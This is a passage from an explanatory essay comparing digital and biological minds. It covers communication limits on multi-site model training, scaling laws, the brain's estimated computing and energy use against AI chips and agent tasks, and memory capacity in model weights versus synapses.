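Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, distinguish four ways to divide the work:

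| Method | What each group of chips holds | What the groups exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A complete copy of the network | Gradients, once per batch of examples |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial sums, at every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of whole layers | Results, where one block meets the next |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the alternative parts of each layer | A token's data, when the part it needs next is elsewhere |

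Tensor parallelism works badly over long distances. It requires the largest Llama 3 model to make three exchanges of data in each of its 126 layers, or 378 per token. According to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026), the computing provider WhiteFibre links two data centres 83 kilometres apart and offers them as one cluster. A signal in fibre takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cover that distance. If every exchange had to cross it once, the Llama model would write at most six tokens a second. At 1,000 kilometres it would need nearly two seconds per token, about six times slower than human speech.

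A pipeline would be much faster. If each of two sites held half the layers, data would cross the gap only once in each direction for each token. Over 1,000 kilometres, the round trip would take 10 milliseconds, allowing up to 100 tokens a second. A mind that met Bostrom's limit could therefore write faster than people talk, as long as its distant parts rarely had to exchange data.

Pipelines leave chips idle, because those with later layers have to wait for those with earlier ones. When a single batch passes through ten groups of chips, each group is idle 90 percent of the time. Splitting the batch into 40 smaller pieces that follow one another through the pipeline cuts the idle time to 18 percent.

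### Limits on the largest training runs

Training uses all four methods at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how much computing a three-month training run could use before communication held it back. They measure computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. They find that, with 2024 hardware and methods, chips start to spend much more time waiting at about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the largest run of that year. Better networks could raise this threshold to about 10<sup>30</sup>. At about 10<sup>31</sup>, adding chips would not help.

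The last limit comes from steps that must happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a network with 100 blocks of layers, where each batch needs four matrix multiplications per block, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, mostly because of delays within and between chips, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is enough time for about 2.2 billion batches. If a batch contains 4 million tokens, the network can process about 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which allows 430 trillion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the whole run takes 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

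The weakest assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size they hardly improve the gradient. Nobody knows exactly where that point lies for very large models, which matters because the limit rises with the square of the batch size. The Chinese company DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model. If batches of that size worked equally well in a giant run, the limit would be about 250 times higher. Wider networks with fewer layers would also raise the limit, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how wide and shallow networks can be made.

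The research group Epoch AI is more optimistic in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, largely because it assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens. It planned a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a hundred times larger than the run that produced xAI's Grok 4, then the largest. The run would use 10 gigawatts at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site would hold a copy of a model with 72 trillion weights and work on its share of each batch for about five seconds. The sites would then take 220 milliseconds to combine their gradients. Distance accounts for only 24 of those milliseconds, and sending so much data takes most of the rest. Even if the sites could not calculate while combining gradients, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days. The fibre network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the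 data centres.

### How companies train across sites

Parts of this plan are already in use. According to *Multicluster training*, Google trained its first Gemini models at several sites by grouping chips into "superpods" of 4,096. Each held one complete copy of the network, and the superpods combined their gradients. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. It split the messages into chunks and sent them while the chips were still calculating, so the chips spent much less time waiting. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 at many sites under one coordinator, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), whereas xAI trained Grok 3 at a single site.

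All of these sites need fast private connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 with simple data parallelism over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reduces the traffic by letting copies of the model differ for a while. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy on its own data. The weights are divided into 24 portions, and the learners send one portion to a central program after each training step, so each portion is sent every 24 steps. The program merges the learners' changes without waiting for slow or broken learners, then sends the result back.

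This also reduces the time lost to chip failures, which become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In a simulation with that failure rate, a conventional system that could continue without its broken parts did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for eight separate learners. A model with 5 billion weights scored about the same on text tests either way, at 69.7 and 69.8. However, the failures were simulated, and the largest model in the experiments had 9 billion weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later model with 12 billion weights, trained in four regions of the United States over links about a million times slower than those in Epoch AI's plan. That model was also 6,000 times smaller than the one in the plan, which explains part of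 the difference.

### What extra size buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

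*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were, because text is never completely predictable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives the study's estimates as *E* = 1.6934, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.3392, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

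| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.903 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.877 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.836 |

Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by 0.018, or less than 1 percent. The model's uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing among 6.8 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.7. Doubling the data as well more than doubles the improvement, but takes four times as much computing as the original run. With the data fixed, an infinitely large network would lower the loss by only 0.085.

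These constants are now mainly of historical interest. When *Chinchilla Scaling* fitted the law again, it estimated *B* at 2,085 instead of 411, with a standard error of nearly 1,300. Estimates can differ this much because nobody measures the constants directly. The usual method, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), starts a search from each of 4,500 points on a grid and keeps the result that fits best. The practical advice has held up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original study's model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per weight whichever sizes they used.

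*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other instead of adding up. On one large set of training runs, the formula cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two-thirds, but the improvement was slight for the predictions furthest from the data. Forecasts about networks hundreds of times larger than today's therefore remain uncertain, even forecasts of loss alone.

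Predicting a model's abilities is harder still, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on following an argument, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right token in those cases from 14 to 82 percent. The average loss falls by 0.018. A model that got slightly better at guessing common phrases could show the same fall without reasoning any better.

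*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways ability departs from the smooth curve. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and on some tasks larger models do worse. In "grokking", a network that memorized its training examples long ago abruptly starts to get new ones right. Ability also depends on methods as well as size. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model could match one from three years earlier with a twenty-seventh of the computing.

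### One large mind or many linked ones

In Google's schemes and Epoch AI's plan, each group of chips or each site holds a complete copy of the network. Adding sites speeds up training or lets the network learn from more data, but doesn't let it grow larger than one site can hold.

A finished model needs even less space. At one byte per weight, Epoch AI's 72-trillion-weight network would fit in the memory of about 375 chips with 192 gigabytes each, though it would need more to store the text it was working on. The planned cluster has 3.7 million chips, so after training it could hold nearly 10,000 copies of the model.

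Genewein and colleagues avoid having to decide whether such a group is one mind. They say a single superintelligence may be a collective of millions of instances, and they define superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts, so the same standard applies either way. This works for measuring what a system can do but is less useful for comparing sizes, since a fair comparison would then be with a human organization, which can also grow far larger than a single brain.

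Bostrom's condition that a brain should work "as a single processing unit" suggests a stricter test, which is whether the parts have to exchange data to complete one step of thought. Chips that split a network's layers between them pass, because none can produce a token alone. Instances that send each other messages fail, as colleagues in an office do, because each can complete a step without the others. By this test, a data centre running thousands of instances contains thousands of minds, each occupying a small part of the building.

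The hardware running one digital mind can be far larger than a brain. A larger network is more capable, provided it has enough data and good training. A mind the size of a dwarf planet is speculative, and so is an emulation that becomes more capable by growing larger than the brain it copies. The claim that computers can grow indefinitely is overstated for a single mind, because its parts have to keep exchanging data, but it is closer to the truth for a population of copies.

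## What digital computation costs in energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use. Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster draws as much power as 50 million brains, but it also does far more computing than one brain. A fair comparison has to measure energy per unit of work, and the result depends heavily on whether that unit is an arithmetic operation, a word or a finished job.

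### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. The estimate is indirect because brains don't do arithmetic on pairs of numbers, so their own speed can't be looked up in FLOP per second. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

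The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he assumes that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so the synapses together receive between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> spikes per second. If modelling the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Working out when each of about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons fires, at 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron, gives the same range. Learning is harder to estimate, but he thinks plausible models of it fit within the range too.

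The range is wide mainly because nobody knows which biological details matter. Scaling up one artificial network that imitates a single neuron very closely would give about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modelling every neuron may be unnecessary.

Another method starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> a second. Estimates for the whole brain range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> a second, depending on the starting figure and whether one scales by weight, neurons or energy.

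All of these are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few would do. He also warns in his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. A brain emulation has to match more than the brain's results, which is one reason the 2008 roadmap's range for emulations starts at 10<sup>18</sup>.

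### Energy per operation

Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation. If matching a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central figure, then a brain running on 20 watts uses 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules per operation. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it uses 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, or 35 times as much. But if 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second are enough to match a brain, the brain uses 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> joules per operation, and the chip is nearly three times as efficient.

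Newer chips save energy mostly by working with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 of its current Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment. The chip alone draws about 1.8 kilowatts, according to early guidance in *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* (Tom's Hardware).

| System | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation |
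|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10<sup>13</sup> | 20 W | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> J |
| Brain, central estimate | 10<sup>15</sup> | 20 W | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> J |
| Brain, high estimate | 10<sup>17</sup> | 20 W | 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> J |
| H100, 16-bit | 10<sup>15</sup> | 700 W | 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> J |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2,500 W | 6.3 × 10<sup>−13</sup> J |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2,500 W | 1.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> J |
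| Rubin, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2,500 W | 7.1 × 10<sup>−14</sup> J |

The 8-bit row is probably the fairest comparison, because the strength of a synapse seems to carry only about 5 bits. At that precision, Rubin hardware would use 143 watts to supply the central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which makes the brain seven times more efficient. The two would be equally efficient if about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second were enough to match a brain. Based on the 2008 roadmap, the same hardware would need between 143 kilowatts and 1.4 terawatts to run an emulation in real time. The upper figure is nearly half of the world's electricity consumption.

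*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, counts each spike at a synapse as one operation instead of converting synapses into FLOP. By that count, a brain does between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey it cites fell below the lower figure. Rubin reaches 7 trillion operations per joule at 8-bit precision.

These figures for chips are peak speeds, and they don't reflect the energy needed to fetch weights from memory. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell works out an extreme case. Suppose a network as large as a brain holds 10<sup>15</sup> bits and its chips sit 3 centimetres from their memory. Moving all those bits once takes about 3,000 joules, and moving them 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, far more than the arithmetic takes. A brain stores the strength of each connection at the synapse that uses it,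 so only the neurons' signals have to travel. Digital hardware can make up much of the difference by using each fetch for many instances of the network. If 1,000 instances used the same weights at the same moment, moving the weights would take 300 watts per instance.

### What Landauer's limit rules out

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

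minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. This minimum follows from the laws of thermodynamics, so it applies to neurons as well as transistors.

At that energy per erasure, 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Carlsmith uses this as a rough ceiling on the computing needed to match a brain. The multiplier circuits in present-day chips erase many bits per operation, which lowers the ceiling to about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second for them. The ceiling isn't strict, because a brain need not work by anything like FLOP. The physicist Jared Kaplan, in notes published by Open Philanthropy, compared such a bound to capping the number of fraudulent votes in an American election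 at the population of the world. He still found it a useful answer to people who say that the brain might be doing any amount of computing.

Brains and chips both use far more energy than the physical minimum. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases 16 bits, which requires at least 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules. At the central estimate, the brain uses about 400,000 times that on each operation, and Rubin about 3 million times. Direct evidence from nerves supports this. The physicist Jess Riedel notes in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that the nerves that carry a signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the information requires. David Wolpert similarly notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit down its axon.

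A computer that never erased anything could go below the limit. An ordinary logic gate loses information when it turns two input bits into one output bit. A reversible gate keeps enough of its input for the machine to run backwards, so it avoids the energy use that erasure requires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on such machines, cautions that reversibility has its own overheads. He estimates that reversible computing has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, while conventional computing has received trillions.

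Cannell thinks practical limits matter more, and that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of them. He calculates that ordinary wire loses a little energy on every nanometre, or 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring. A synapse that multiplies with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charged particles to average out the noise, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across all its synapses. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. If he is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve on it.

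*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that this energy use comes from a choice of design. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Storing a bit reliably takes more energy than storing it unreliably, but a suitable circuit could recover most of that energy. Cannell's analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, but physics would allow a digital multiplication to use less than 0.32.

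Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy in their signals, and accepted that he should say so every time. With that qualification, the two sides agree on nearly all the physics but disagree about whether anyone will build superconducting or reversible machines, which thermodynamics can't determine. Even by Cannell's figures, a conventional machine could be 5 to 50 times more efficient than a brain.

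### Hinton's case for mortal computers

In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital computers use so much energy because people designed them to follow instructions exactly. A program has to give the same result on every machine. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of power, because each transistor must switch between 0 and 1 decisively enough that noise and small flaws never change the answer.

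A machine that learns its task might not need such precision. In an analogue circuit, a signal of 0.3 volts across a component with a conductance of 2 microsiemens produces a current of 0.6 microamperes, the product of the two numbers. Currents that meet in one wire add up, so the circuit multiplies and adds without the hundreds or thousands of transistors that a digital chip would use. If a flaw raises the conductance to 2.2 microsiemens, the current is 10 percent too high, but a network that learns on that circuit can adjust its other settings to compensate.

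The adjusted settings then suit only that circuit. They would give wrong answers on another circuit with different flaws, so the knowledge is lost when the device breaks. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A new device could still learn by imitating an old one's outputs, but he expects that to be slow and painful, as education is for people. Identical digital copies can pool what they learn much faster.

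Learning on such a device is also difficult. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradient, needs an accurate description of every calculation in the network, and nobody has one for a circuit full of unknown flaws. Hinton has proposed an algorithm that works without such a description, but he says backpropagation scales much better than anything yet found for analogue hardware. He therefore concludes that digital computation, though it uses a lot of power, is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. On this view, the extra energy makes exact copying and efficient learning possible.

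Hardware so far only partly supports the idea that giving up exactness would save a great deal of energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) also states that the gains depend on using a circuit's natural physics, but describes them as theoretical. *Mortal Computation* (2023), which develops Hinton's idea, lists how to measure the energy efficiency of such machines among its open questions.

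The review *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015) found that analogue circuits save energy where low accuracy is good enough. Each additional bit of precision requires many more charged particles, and Cannell estimates that digital multipliers start to use less energy than analogue ones at around 8 bits. The best analogue AI chips he found came close to his estimate of the brain's energy efficiency only at less than 4 bits.

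Digital chips now achieve much of this saving too. Rubin uses about a ninth as much energy per operation at 4 bits as at 16, and every copy of a 4-bit network is still identical. Olin-Ammentorp suggests that brain-inspired chips should stop competing on low-energy multiplication, which the industry is already improving fast, and instead put dense memory next to the circuits that use it, learn in place, and avoid converting signals between analogue and digital form.

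One compromise is to train a network digitally and load the finished weights onto analogue chips. The network's knowledge is then not lost if a chip fails, though each chip runs the network slightly differently.

### Energy per word

The number of operations is a poor measure of thinking, since two systems can do very different numbers of them to write the same sentence. Olin-Ammentorp therefore also compares people and models by the word. At 200 words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules for each word it speaks. This figure includes the energy for everything else the brain is doing, which he defends because a brain can't switch the rest off. Twelve language models on Nvidia chips used clearly less energy per word than people do, but this depended on handling many requests together.

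The energy a model uses per token depends heavily on its workload. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by a whole server running a model with 27 billion weights. Each token took 0.92 joules when 16 chat requests arrived every second, and 3 joules when only one did. The model used about 30 joules per token when it solved mathematics problems one at a time, and 58 when it worked alone as a coding agent.

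At 1.3 tokens per word, the busy server used 1.2 joules per word, a fifth of what a speaker uses. The lone agent used 76 joules per word, nearly 13 times as much as the speaker. It used more because no other requests shared the model's weights, the server kept drawing power while the agent's programs and tests ran, and each step involved processing more text as the context grew.

People also use the least brain energy per word when they speak. Someone who spends eight hours carefully writing 1,000 words uses 576 joules per word.

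### Energy per task

Published estimates for one short chatbot answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 estimates covering 20 kinds of AI task, found that estimates for short answers differ mostly because of model size and what is counted. Google's figure, for example, is 0.24 watt-hours when everything is counted and 0.10 when only the active chips are. The five estimates for typical large commercial systems differ by no more than a factor of 1.8. Bahi's reference value is 0.34 watt-hours, close to the median of 0.31 in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*.

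An answer with long reasoning takes about 4.7 watt-hours, while a job for a coding agent takes about 150, because the agent calls its model repeatedly and rereads a growing record of its work. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites measurements in which coding agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The 150 figure is rough because Bahi's agent estimates rest on the logs of two users. One of them, Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, had to scale up from estimates for ordinary queries because providers don't disclose how much energy rereading takes. Luo and colleagues measured their agent directly, at 830 watt-hours per task, but on a server doing nothing else.

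Failed attempts also use energy. If each attempt uses 100 watt-hours and a quarter fail, each success uses about 133 watt-hours on average. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), which calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored, suggests that energy per successful task may be a better measure than energy per token. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) reports an experiment by Panigrahy and Tyagi in which agents used about four times as much energy per success as a single call to a model on the same tasks. Agents used less energy per success than a single call when a tool saved the model from writing a long text, as a calculator program does with long multiplication.

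Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, come closest to measuring energy per unit of useful work. They gave models 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and counted a task as done if an AI judge rated the result at least as good as a human expert's. GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, used 119 watt-hours per task, including failures.

| Job | Energy | Time a brain runs on it (20 W) | Time a whole body runs on it (100 W) |
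|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with long reasoning (Bahi) | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Professional task, GLM 5.2 (Zeinali and colleagues) | 119 Wh | 6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Coding-agent job (Bahi) | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Coding task on an otherwise idle server (Luo and colleagues) | 830 Wh | 42 hours | 8 hours |

GLM 5.2 saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time per task and used 73 watt-hours for each hour saved. That is 3.6 times what an expert's brain uses in an hour, but less than the expert's whole body uses. Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B did less of the work but used only about 26 watt-hours per hour saved, slightly more than a brain uses in an hour. Compared with experts who used AI themselves, GLM 5.2 saved much less time, and its energy use rose to roughly 210 watt-hours per hour saved.

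These results probably make the models look better than they are. The judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, and the calculations leave out the time someone would need to find the failures and redo them. The expert's body also keeps using energy when a model takes over the work, so the model's electricity adds to that energy use instead of replacing it.

Training a model also takes a lot of energy before it can be used. A human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours by the age of 25, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with training a model of only 10 billion weights. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run would use as much energy in 100 days as 1.1 million people do in their first 25 years. However, a model has to be trained only once for all its instances, whereas every person has to grow up separately.

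Digital efficiency is also improving quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Demand could still grow faster than efficiency. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten jobs and asked a chatbot 20 short questions every day, this would require about 63 gigawatts. That is nearly as much as all the world's data centres were expected to draw in 2026, and about three times the 20 gigawatts used by a billion human brains.

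The brain uses far less energy than a model working alone on its own server, but this advantage disappears when a busy server generates ordinary text. For single operations, the brain's advantage depends on an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Analogue machines might match the ability of digital ones on far less power, but this is speculative. The claim that physics prevents computers from becoming more efficient than brains is overstated.

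## How much a digital mind remembers, and how accurately

Bostrom expects a machine brain to store far more information than a biological one and retrieve it faster. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly credits today's language models with "perfect recall" of a 300-page book, the amount of text that fits into a 128,000-token context window.

A language model can get information from files, its context window or its weights. Files and context windows store text exactly, though a model can still miss or misuse what is in them. Weights keep only part of what the model read in training.

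### Finding things in files

A computer can store a file for years and read back every character, because it also stores extra bits that let it detect and correct errors. A 100,000-word book takes up about 600 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte drive holds about 1.7 million such books.

A model has to read a file before it can use it. The chip that could read a book in about six seconds at best would need nearly four months to read the whole drive, so the system needs a way to find the relevant passages. In one common method, retrieval-augmented generation, a program splits documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, then copies the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's into the context window. If the program finds the right passage 90 percent of the time and the model reads it correctly 95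 percent of the time, only about 86 percent of the answers will be right, even if the files contain no errors.

AI agents also write files for their own later use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares these notes to the diaries of people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories. The notes carry facts from one session to the next, whether or not they can replace lasting learning. People can keep files too, so a digital mind's advantage over a person with a computer is that it searches and reads them faster.

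### How much weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's weights can hold by training small models on random strings. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by memorizing. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and each string carried 704 bits.

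After training, the researchers calculated how many bits someone would need to write the strings down with the model's help. A string that the model predicts perfectly needs almost none, while one that it has never seen needs all 704. The saving is what the model has memorized:

bits memorized = (number of strings × 704) − bits still needed with the model's help

This total rose with the number of strings, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. The average across models was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

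Morris and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because training doesn't always find the best way to store something. Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in its own family of small networks.

Kimi K3's three trillion weights could hold about 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or 1.35 terabytes, at 3.6 bits per weight, and 0.3 terabytes at 0.8 bits per weight. The higher figure is an extrapolation from networks with at most 20 million weights, which are at least 150,000 times smaller.

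### How much a brain can hold

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimates how much a single synapse can store. Larger synapses are stronger, so the team measured the sizes of synapses in a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so if experience sets their strength precisely, they should be the same size.

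In 17 such pairs, the typical variation was only about 8 percent, while synapses in general differed in size by a factor of up to 60. With that much variation, an observer could, more than two-thirds of the time, tell apart two sizes that differ by about 17 percent. It takes about 26 steps of 17 percent to cover a factor of 60, and specifying one of 26 strengths takes log<sub>2</sub> 26 = 4.7 bits.

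If every one of the 164 trillion synapses in a human neocortex held 4.7 bits, the total would be about 7.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or 96 terabytes. That is about 70 times the higher estimate for Kimi K3, but the synapse estimate is based on a handful of synapses from rats. It also assumes the brain can use all the information its synapses hold. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that such totals describe what an ideal observer could read by inspecting each synapse, whereas a brain can use only what its neurons can retrieve and express as spikes. The paper also notes that a synapse's location can store information. If a new synapse could form on any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of neuron would hold another 10 bits.

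The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer) instead measured what people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes or days later. To allow for lucky guesses, he often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material.

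*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) explains one of Landauer's methods, which assumes that people store each picture as a random code. If someone sees 2,500 pictures and stores a 14-bit code for each, there are 16,384 possible codes, so a new picture has about a 14 percent chance of matching one already in use. When the person is then shown an old picture and a new one and asked which is old, they have to guess if the codes match. Half of those guesses will be wrong, giving an overall error rate of about 7 percent. Landauer worked backwards from people's real error rates to estimate a code length of 10 to 14 bits per item.

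People remembered about 2 bits for each second they spent on the material, whatever it was. At that rate, 70 years of 16-hour days would add up to about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Landauer's round figure for a lifetime was 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Merkle considers that figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

| Memory | Estimated capacity or content |
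|---|---|
| Text in a million-token context window | 4 × 10<sup>7</sup> bits |
| What a person remembers from a lifetime (Landauer) | 10<sup>9</sup> bits |
| Kimi K3's weights, at 0.8 bits each | 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits |
| A one-terabyte drive | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits |
| Kimi K3's weights, at 3.6 bits each | 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits |
| Synapses of a human neocortex, at 4.7 bits each | 7.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits |

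The model could hold about 10,000 human lifetimes of memories by Landauer's measure, but less than a fiftieth of what a brain holds by the count of synapses. Bostrom chose Landauer's measure, which favours machines. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he cites an estimate of a billion bits for human memory and says that a brain stores about a hundredth as much as a cheap smartphone. This compares how much people could recall with how much a phone's hardware could hold.

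The neocortex would hold 16 times more than Kimi K3 even if all 16 bits of each of the model's weights counted as storage. The model does better if we compare how much each actually remembers, but Landauer's figure for people reflects how slowly they take things in. It doesn't show how much they could hold if they learned faster, and Bostrom says it is unclear whether anyone fills their long-term memory in an ordinary lifetime.

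Bits are also a poor measure of knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult has learned 12.5 million bits about English, nearly all of it about what words mean. They assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and has learned one bit about each word on each of 300 dimensions of meaning, which gives 12 million bits. Grammar adds only about 700 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 3.5 million weights could store this much information, yet no network that small has an adult's command of English. The estimate includes the bits needed to distinguish English from the other languages a child might have had to learn, but not whatever a brain needs to use that knowledge.

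### Facts that weights get wrong

Language models know about a wider range of subjects than any single person could. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, leading models score above 90 percent, while experts with doctorates score around 70. Some of the questions require reasoning as well as memory.

Even so, models retain only a small part of what they read. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it has room for about one bit per 500 tokens, enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question about each page. It can keep patterns that many texts share and facts that come up often, but it has to lose most of the rest.

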